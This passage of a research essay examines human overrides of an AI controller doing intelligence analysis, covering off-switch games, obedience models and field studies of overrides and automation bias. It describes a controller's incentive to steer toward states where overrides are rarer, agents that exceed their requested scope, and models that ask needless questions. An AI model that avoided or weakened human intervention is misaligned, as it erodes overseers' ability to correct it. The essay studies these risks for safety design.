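The adherence-aware model of the previous section loses this advantage because it maximises reward with the overrides included. Its switch from X to Y is harmless in itself, because the analyst can override the second step of Y just as easily. But the same calculation gives a higher value to states where overrides are rarer. If the analyst allows the second step of X with probability 0.5 in one state and 0.9 in another, X is worth 22.5 points in the first state and 36.5 in the second, and the controller would give up as many as 14 points to reach the second.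 The calculation doesn't distinguish between an analyst who overrides less because they are satisfied and one who overrides less because they have fewer chances to.

Once the first step has gone ahead in this example, ignoring overrides loses 2.5 points, which seems a modest loss for removing the controller's incentive to avoid them. Where the loss is larger, a designer could use a single adherence level for the whole task. No state would then be better than another for avoiding overrides, although the controller would still tend to favour plans that depend less on later steps. Models that include the analyst's attention or engagement in the state can anticipate more, but they also restore the incentive. A designer who uses one should exclude any action that affects the analyst's ability to step in from those available to the controller.

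Some overrides should influence the controller's plan. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people interrupt every night at two o'clock. It should not resist, but it should avoid being in the middle of something delicate at that hour. They leave this problem open and suspect it needs a completely different solution. An analyst who takes over the search every afternoon would likewise want the controller to allow the takeover and avoid being in the middle of delicate work when it happens.

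### Overrides as evidence of what the analyst wants

An agent that ignores overrides tolerates them but learns nothing from them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent would actually want a person to be able to stop it. Their argument has four main premises:

1. The agent's goal is to maximise the person's utility, and it has no separate goal of its own.
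2. The agent is uncertain how much utility its proposed action would bring.
3. The person knows, and allows the action only if it is better than nothing.
4. Consulting the person costs nothing.

The controller can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the analyst decide. Suppose it is considering a query to another agency that is equally likely to gain the analyst 10 points or lose 6 by revealing whom the analyst is investigating. Acting at once is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 6 = 2$ points on average, and dropping the query is worth 0. Letting the analyst decide is worth 5, because the analyst allows the query only when it is useful. The controller therefore gains 3 points by deferring. Deferring still helps when the controller is almost sure the query is good, but the gain shrinks as its confidence grows and disappears when it is certain.

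The controller gains from deferring only if the analyst's decision is related to the query's worth, and it has a reason to defer only if it treats the override as information about that worth. If it instead treats the analyst as a part of the environment that stops queries at random with a fixed probability, deferring is worth between 0 and 2 points and is never better than acting.

People also make mistakes. If the analyst decides wrongly with probability $e$, deferring is worth $5 - 8e$ points, which beats acting at once only when $e$ is below 0.375. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general condition for an agent whose belief about the action's utility $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Deferring is the best choice exactly when

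$$\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[p'(U)] > |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

$p(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of utility $U$, and its slope $p'(U)$ measures how strongly the person's decision depends on that utility. $C$ is the event that the person reverses what the agent would have done alone. The left side is large when the agent is unsure and the person is discerning. The right side is the loss the agent would expect if the same reversals happened at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

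An agent that underrates its own knowledge becomes less useful, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from, which is a drawback for a controller with many sources and tools.

The assumption that the person knows everything relevant is a poor fit for intelligence analysis. The controller may have read documents the analyst hasn't seen, and the analyst has knowledge of the sources that the controller lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an agent in this position sometimes does better by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person.

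In their example, an agent has code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the agent knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version running** | +3 | −5 |
| **New version running** | −1 | +5 |

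If the agent always asks, the user's best rule is to allow the code only on the new version, for an average of 1 point. If the agent runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. If the agent could tell the user which code it had, the user could decide with full information and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues proved that when either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. This supports showing the analyst the evidence behind an analysis agent's proposed search. Giving the person only a little more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, is less reliable because it can sometimes reduce the agent's incentive to defer.

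In both the off-switch game and *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses whether to consult the person. *The Oversight Game* deliberately rules out overrides unless the agent asks. These results therefore concern an agent's reasons for allowing human control. They don't replace the analyst's power to override the controller whether or not it agrees.

### Obedience and a wrong model of the person

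If overrides are evidence about what a person wants, an agent that has seen enough of them might serve the person better by disobeying. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this possibility in *Should Robots be Obedient?* At each step a person orders an action, and the robot (their word for any autonomous system) may follow the order or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or thoroughness. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and picks the action with the highest estimated value.

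Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model is correct, an ideal robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and the two do equally well only if the person never makes mistakes. In simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It eventually gained most from disobeying the most erratic people, but took longer to learn what they wanted.

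The result depends heavily on the features in the model. Suppose an analyst keeps refusing productive queries because they would reveal the target of the investigation. If secrecy isn't among the features, the controller can only attribute the refusals to mistakes or to a dislike of productive searches. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models had unnecessary features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always followed orders. A designer who is unsure what analysts care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

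The robot can also look for signs that its model is incomplete. If it estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the orders most probable, it should nearly always agree with an order after learning from that order alone. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders and check how often each one, taken alone, would have led it to choose the same action. If it disagreed too often, it kept obeying. This removed much of the harm from missing features and did no harm when the model was complete. Misjudging how error-prone the person was also left the maximum-likelihood robot's actions unchanged, but it changed those of the theoretically ideal robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

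An analysis agent can benefit from this kind of inference without disobeying, because the analyst leaves most steps to it. It can carry out every override and use its estimate of the analyst's aims only for the other steps. It then gives up the gain from refusing mistaken orders, but the analyst can still correct it if its model is wrong.

### Corrections from real people

Both lines of theory assume that a person judges the action in front of them. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked this by recording eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. People took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, and the quality of its current action hardly differed between these moments and the rest. Their corrections were worse than careful demonstrations and often followed a different approach from the one the robot eventually settled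 on, such as grasping an object from the other side.

If analysts behave in the same way, a controller that blames the action they override will often blame the wrong one. After three searches that find nothing, an analyst may veto a sensible fourth one. The veto is evidence that the searches as a whole are going badly, but only weak evidence about the fourth one.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as suggestions worth exploring. Their method gives the robot a small bonus for actions that a person took during an intervention. If the bonus counted towards the value of earlier states, the robot would learn to value the mistakes that led people to step in, so the method keeps a second set of values without the bonus and uses it to judge what comes next. In tests with simulated and real robots, the method had success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of competing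 methods and required about 30 per cent less human effort. The competitors included methods that copied the corrections and one that penalised whatever came just before them. The studies were small, and moving objects on a table is very different from analysing intelligence, but the finding about timing seems likely to apply to other work in which people watch for progress.

Developers of language models can use corrections as further training examples. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested this on models that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the description. A rule-based program stood in for the human supervisor, and people who checked its verdicts nearly always agreed with them. Training on the corrections usually worked, but in four runs (all three with Qwen2.5-3B and one with another model) the trained model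 also lost too many of its legitimate questions, the ones it should ask when a request really is ambiguous. A supervisor who counted only needless questions would have missed this problem, because those did decrease.

Zavattari and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity, which in four of the five models showed that the request was unambiguous even when the model went on to ask about it. The correction therefore told the model nothing new about the request, and the fault was in how the model used information it already had. An analyst who overrides such an agent could explain the request again and still get the same question next time. When the researchers instructed Qwen2.5-3B not to ask unnecessary questions, the supervising program had to step in more often in all three runs.

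## Whether overrides improve the result

A controller should treat an override as a correction only if analysts are usually right when they override. They are more likely to be right if they have information the model lacks, such as that a source has recently become unreliable, or if they care about something the model leaves out, such as keeping the investigation secret. They are more likely to be wrong if they are reacting to a run of bad luck, following a habit, or avoiding a search because its results take a long time to read.

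These causes should produce different patterns in the results. If analysts override because they have private information, their overrides should help most where the controller has little data. If they are reacting to noise, their overrides should be wrong about half the time. If they want to save effort, they should mostly replace laborious actions with easier ones. An override that serves a goal the controller lacks may score worse on the controller's own measure, so an evaluation has to measure that goal too.

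Even a perceptive analyst can make a good controller worse. When each choice is simply right or wrong,

$$\text{accuracy with overrides} = \text{controller's accuracy} + \text{errors corrected} - \text{errors introduced}$$

Suppose an analyst overrides 70 per cent of the controller's wrong choices, correcting them all, and 10 per cent of its right ones. If the controller is wrong in 30 cases out of 100, the analyst corrects 21 errors and introduces 7. If the controller is wrong in only 10, the same analyst corrects 7 errors and introduces 9. As controllers improve, analysts have to become more selective to avoid making the results worse overall.

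### Why raw comparisons mislead

People choose which cases to override, and those cases differ from the rest even before the override. Comparing the results of the two groups therefore doesn't, by itself, show whether overrides help.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) uses about 66,000 sales forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. In each company, software forecast the demand for a product, and staff then met to decide whether to adjust the figure. The manufacturers adjusted 61 to 92 per cent of their monthly forecasts, while the retailer adjusted 14 per cent of its weekly forecasts for one group of products and 8 per cent for another.

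| Forecasts | Software's median error | Median error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, left alone | 13.6% | – |
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, left alone | 13.5% | – |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% |

At the manufacturers, when staff raised the software's forecasts, they reduced the median error by 2.6 points. The raised forecasts still had a median error 4 points larger than the ones staff left alone, because the software had done much worse on those products to begin with.

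In general, let $Y_1$ be the result of a case if someone overrides and $Y_0$ the result if nobody does, and let $O$ be 1 in the cases where someone did override. Then

$$E[Y_1 \mid O{=}1] - E[Y_0 \mid O{=}0] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid O{=}1]}_{\text{effect of the overrides}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid O{=}1] - E[Y_0 \mid O{=}0]}_{\text{selection}}$$

For the raised forecasts, the same sum using medians instead of averages is $4.0 = -2.6 + 6.6$. Selection (6.6) was more than twice as large as the effect (-2.6) and had the opposite sign.

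*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, reports that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it. The earlier version suggests why. Large downward adjustments went in the right direction about 80 per cent of the time, but small upward ones did so only 55 per cent of the time at the manufacturers and 36 per cent at the retailer, which is worse than chance.

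Small adjustments therefore look like reactions to noise, and upward ones like optimism about sales. Both problems seem hard to correct. Fildes and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, permission to make small changes was enough to persuade many people to use a model, but in the companies Fildes and colleagues studied, small changes were the most likely to be a waste of time.

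The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the average error from 29 to 40 per cent, because some were very inaccurate. The retailer's software was so poor that repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate, so improving on its forecasts doesn't necessarily show that staff knew much about the market.

Fildes and colleagues could compare the software's forecast for each product with the human-adjusted one because the software recorded its own figure and both could be checked against actual sales. Most decisions don't allow this comparison; if a shop keeps a product, for example, nobody sees what would have happened if it had withdrawn it. Measuring the effect of overrides in such cases requires blocking some of them at random.

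### Blocking overrides at random

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment with a car parts retailer whose tool picked out products to withdraw from particular stores. Merchants who disagreed could keep the product, and they overrode the tool 71 per cent of the time. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15 per cent of the stores and the merchants in the rest, so both methods were tested on the same products.

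The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They lost money on products with mature or declining sales but made money on products with growing sales. In most of the supplementary analyses, the gain per product was roughly three times the loss, so growing products must have been a small minority for the overall result to be negative. We would expect this pattern if merchants had private information because, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, a tool has little sales history for a new product, so the merchant is more likely to have information the tool lacks.

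*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that blocked overrides at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a default discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in one kind of clothing can replace it with a larger one. The managers did not know about the experiment and proposed discounts as usual.

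Before each experiment, the company's software predicted how each manager's price would affect the profit margin, compared with the algorithm's price. The first experiment covered about 33,000 products and included only the half of the overrides with the worst predicted effects. Blocking these overrides for 15 days raised prices by 30 per cent and cut sales by 65 per cent, but more than tripled profit.

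The larger experiment covered 650,000 products and lasted 13 days. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue from the products concerned fell by 38 per cent, and profit did not change significantly. The effect on profit again differed between overrides. Blocking those with above-median predictions reduced profit, while blocking the others appeared to increase it, although that increase could have been due to chance.

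Zalando's prediction is much like the override cost in the ten-hour example, which never shows a gain from an override. Some overrides at Zalando did improve the result, so the software's figures were more useful for ranking overrides than for deciding whether to allow them.

Huelden and colleagues believe some overrides did so well because managers could exceed the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change per week. On their account, the model already predicted that a bigger discount would be profitable, but only a human could authorise it. These successes may therefore have had little to do with managers knowing more than the model. If overrides of an analysis agent succeed for the same reason, its designer might do better to relax the limits than to rely on analysts to exceed them.

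The harmful overrides came from managers giving a product the same discount in every country, although demand differed between countries. They had too many products to set each country's discount separately. This helps to reconcile the experiment with the finding that large adjustments to forecasts were the most successful. A large departure from the machine's choice is likely to improve the result if it reflects a known event, such as a promotion, but likely to worsen it if the person has applied a single rule to cases that the machine can distinguish.

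Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices because they expect to be left with unsold stock, and the benefit of clearing it may come after the experiment ends. The profit analysis probably undervalues such overrides.

### Saving effort and using local knowledge

Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. In "information deviations", the packers had found a better solution, such as fitting foldable goods into smaller boxes. In "complexity deviations", they were unwilling or unable to follow the instructions exactly, since using a bigger box is easier than packing a smaller one tightly.

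Sun and colleagues tested the adjusted box sizes described earlier by randomly assigning orders to the old algorithm or the new one. On the packages it targeted, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switches to larger boxes from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent. The experiment doesn't show the effect of the overrides, because packers were free to override either algorithm. Sun and colleagues also report that deviations increased packing time, but the selection problem could account for some of that increase, because awkward orders probably take longer to pack anyway and also tempt people to deviate.

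An analyst may override an agent just to save effort, for example by replacing a search that returns 300 pages of shipping records with one that returns a map. The controller's log would record the same substitution if the analyst knew the map was more useful. One way to tell these motives apart is to make the original search less laborious, for instance by summarising its results, and see whether the overrides stop.

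Managers assigned cases better than an algorithm did in an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave the agency's analysts lists of cases drawn up either by their managers or by an algorithm. Using the algorithm cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, presumably because the managers knew which cases suited which analyst. The managers made the assignments themselves rather than correcting the algorithm's, so this is evidence about the value of what people know, and only indirectly about overrides. Suggesting a completion date for a case raised timely completion by about 4 points, an effect almost as large.

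### When the machine's score is wrong

A software fault gave child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, false risk scores, which made it possible to study whether they noticed. Researchers could not ethically have done this deliberately. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined 11,802 reports to the county's child-welfare hotline from before and after the county introduced a scoring tool in August 2016. Hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. The tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be taken into care or reported again. It also labelled some reports "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave these uninvestigated.

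The fault wrongly set some of the tool's inputs to zero. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score understated the risk and about 30 per cent of the others.

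The staff had information the tool lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and they could still look up the correct records in the county's database. They had also learned the job before they had the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who started later would do as well.

These figures support letting staff override the tool, although staff still accepted more than half of the mistaken labels. Staff also sometimes overrode the tool for reasons other than their judgement of the score. For example, they might leave a high-risk report uninvestigated because someone had visited the family recently.

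A "mistaken" score here is one that differs from what the tool would have shown without the fault, so it is not necessarily wrong about the child. The county's later decisions offer a partial check. Among investigated reports with scores of 11 to 15, the county provided services to the family in more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This check covers only reports that staff chose to investigate, so if they wrongly overrode the tool and closed a case, the data contain no visit that could have revealed the mistake.

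Overrides can also change who is harmed by the remaining errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. In Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated recommended sentences, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Allegheny County's staff showed no clear racial difference in their willingness to follow the tool.

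An intelligence analyst might override only a few searches and still do damage if they were mainly the ones that could have contradicted a favourite hypothesis. A count of errors corrected and introduced would not show this damage.

### Combining people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. The paper reports results in Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation so that experiments with different measures can be compared.

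| Comparison | Average difference ($g$) |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People did better with the AI's help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the combination beat both depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

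One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent, so people introduced four more errors per hundred reviews than they corrected. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its advice. They must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the most valuable overrides would come from analysts who could have done the search well without the controller.

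Explanations and confidence ratings, which designers often add to help people judge when to trust a system, made no significant difference. Combinations lost more on tasks where people chose from fixed options ($g = -0.27$) than on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The creative tasks showed a small gain that was not significant, and only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks. An analysis agent's work includes both kinds, since choosing the next source is a decision among options and writing a hypothesis is closer to creation.

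In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. A controller, by contrast, acts unless someone stops it, so an analyst who isn't sure may well do nothing. Both good and bad overrides should therefore be rarer than these experiments imply. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation.

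AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023. If the pattern in the table still holds, giving a person the final decision now lowers measured performance on more tasks than it did then. An organisation may have other reasons to keep a person in charge, such as legal responsibility, but the person will not necessarily make the answers more accurate.

### Editing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied overrides in tasks with several linked steps, which makes it more relevant to analysis agents than most experiments. A language model wrote a plan for an everyday task, such as booking flights or paying a credit card bill, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The 248 participants were divided into four groups. One could edit the plan, another could step in while the model carried it out, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

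At each step, people who were able to intervene could approve the agent's action, send it a comment, or choose a different action themselves. They chose a different action 445 times and sent comments 254 times.

| Task | No involvement | Stepping in only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
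| Plan a trip (correct plan, poorly executed) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The percentages are rates of successful completion. On average, human involvement made no significant difference, but it had clear effects on particular tasks. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. Editing the plan let a few people do this. The alarm plan needed no changes, and people who edited it reduced the agent's success. In the trip task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request, and only people who could step in while it worked could correct the choice.

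Participants often could not tell which plans needed editing. Three of the six plans had flaws, but among people who could see the plans and not edit them, at most about a fifth of either group distrusted any given flawed plan. All three correct plans became worse on average when people could edit them. The formula predicts this for people who override without being able to tell good choices from bad ones.

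He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Today's agents would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, so editors would have fewer to fix but just as many chances to make a plan worse. The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the tasks. An analyst editing a plan for a familiar region could do considerably better.

### From single decisions to a whole search

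Most of this evidence is about decisions that hardly affect one another, but the effect of an override in a search depends on the steps that follow.

He and colleagues found that an agent succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time when its plan missed part of the task or put two actions into one step, 59 per cent when the plan had smaller faults, and 67 per cent when the plan was of high quality. An override that repairs or introduces a serious fault in the initial plan could therefore affect the result far more than any correction to a single forecast.

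The effect of an override in a search also depends on whether the analyst overrides the next step. In the ten-hour example, when only the analyst knew that the full image search (A) would be fast, putting the full transcripts (C) first cut the total from 46 points to 28, because the controller then chose the quick image search. If the analyst overrides that choice with A, the total returns to 46.

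An experiment designed like Zalando's would make this analyst's choice look worse than it is. If the researchers granted each request with a probability of one half, putting C first would appear to lose 9 points on average. With full control, the analyst would get the transcripts early and lose nothing.

Researchers could avoid this by randomising whole investigations, letting analysts override the controller throughout some and not at all in others, and comparing the final answers. This would measure the value of the power to override, which designers must decide whether to grant, but it would not show which overrides were good. The randomisation would also be hard to conceal. A manager with thousands of products may not notice that one discount never took effect, but an analyst will notice at once if the agent ignores a request, and may stop making requests or stop using the agent.

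Software allows a comparison that shops and hotlines can't make. When an analyst overrides a search, the system can copy its current state and run the controller's choice in the background while the analyst's choice goes ahead. A reviewer who doesn't know which branch is which can then compare the two sets of findings. The comparison is imperfect because the background branch gets no further help from the analyst, and the method is unsuitable for actions with outside effects, such as a query to another agency. But most of an analysis agent's work is reading, and a second copy can read the port records without such effects.

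## Whether the power to override keeps the analyst in control

Analysts with an override button may hardly use it in a year, perhaps because the agent chose well, or perhaps because they stopped watching it after the first month. The log would look the same in both cases, but in the second the analysts would not have been in control.

The power to override is therefore only part of control. An analyst has meaningful control over one of the controller's choices if all of the following are true:

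1. The analyst sees the choice before it is too late to change it.
2. They understand it well enough to judge it.
3. They have time to judge it.
4. They have a real alternative.
5. They have the authority to insist on that alternative.
6. They act when action is needed.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. In the ten-hour example, an analyst who starts with the transcript sample has no time to consider whether to run the full image search. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could disagree with a "mandatory" label but could not set it aside without a supervisor. The last condition concerns what the analyst would do if the controller chose badly, so it can hold even if the controller never chooses badly.

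### Three analysts with the same button

An analyst who reads every proposed search and knows the sources well is in control even if they never override, provided every proposal is sensible. The results don't show this control, because they would be the same if the analyst paid no attention.

Another analyst leaves the agent running and reads only the final report. This analyst never sees the agent's individual choices and so can't correct them, however much authority the agency has granted. The decision to delegate does seem to be a way of exercising control, especially after months of checking the agent's work. But the analyst keeps control of the answer only if they would notice a bad search from reading the report, and a report rarely mentions the sources the agent didn't search.

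The hardest case is an analyst who watches closely and vetoes often, while the controller chooses what to propose. In the ten-hour example, suppose this analyst wants the full transcripts first but can only veto. They have to veto the full image search, then the transcript sample, and then hope the controller breaks the tie between the last two actions in their favour. This is a nuisance with four actions and unworkable with fifty sources, and vetoes can't produce a search that isn't on the controller's list. If the controller keeps proposing searches based on the theory that the freighter used a false name, the analyst could veto twenty of them without the agent ever looking up who owns the ship.

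Judging actions one at a time can also fail because an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that five queries about one person may each be harmless but together amount to an investigation that nobody authorised. Software practitioners described a similar problem in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Their agents stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

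Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that in some tasks, people work out what would count as success only by engaging with drafts and alternatives, so taking part helps to create the goal. That is a deeper reason to worry about who sets the agenda. The argument is conceptual, and it applies poorly to a question like whether a ship called at a port in March, but better to one like what a group is planning. In the second case, an analyst who only vetoes controls many actions but not the inquiry, and may end up with an answer to a question that the controller shaped. To control the inquiry, the analyst needs the power to redirect it and some way of knowing what the agent has left out.

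### Accepting wrong advice

Medical experiments provide some of the best evidence on whether people intervene when they need to, because the researchers know the right answer and can plant wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and twelve of the other forty were wrong.

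| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the experiment measured responses to a simulated product, so the figures may not apply in clinics.

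A more recent study, by Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham, supports the same conclusion. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the test set had 60 mammograms, and that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. When the AI missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent without AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* An abstract of the study, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports that readers also looked at each point slightly more briefly in the false-alarm cases than they did without AI.

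Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic reasoning score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. The score covered all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably larger.

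*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a figure that appears to contradict these results but measures something different. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The 560 include all the cases where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so 7 per cent is not the share of wrong advice that the experts accepted. The experts had also formed their own view first, which may have made them less likely to accept wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but the experts' errors appeared larger when they were short of time.

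The people in these experiments at least had to make a decision, whereas an analyst who pays no attention to a controller has the same effect as one who agrees with it.

### Watching for a long time

Even an analyst who starts by checking every choice may not keep it up. Research on vigilance usually finds that people detect less as time passes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* found that the brain activity associated with monitoring weakened the longer people supervised an automated simulator.

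*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research in which people monitored highly reliable systems less well than unreliable ones. Even when reliability was low, people who supervised the automation noticed fewer errors than people who did the task by hand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect such findings to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when needed. Even a careful analyst who never has to override an agent is therefore at some risk of ceasing to check its work.

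### How people supervise language-model agents

Coding agents provide the largest body of data on how people supervise language models that act, because many ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's own agent, Claude Code, mainly between late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

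Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise may be mere substitution. Someone who approves every command can refuse at the prompt, while someone who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up earlier. And many interruptions are not attempts to correct the agent. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 per cent from users who already had enough help to carry on alone. Only 5 per cent were to change the requirements. (A language model assigned these reasons.)

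Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the permission prompts they saw. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. For a controlled coding study, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

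Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. People who rush through prompts reach their fiftieth sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Still, people would have to be several times more alert on real projects before manual approval became a dependable safeguard.

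Developers' accounts suggest that people who check an agent's work don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to examine requests less closely. An intelligence analyst could likewise check every sentence of an agent's report without ever looking at the queries the agent sent to produce it.

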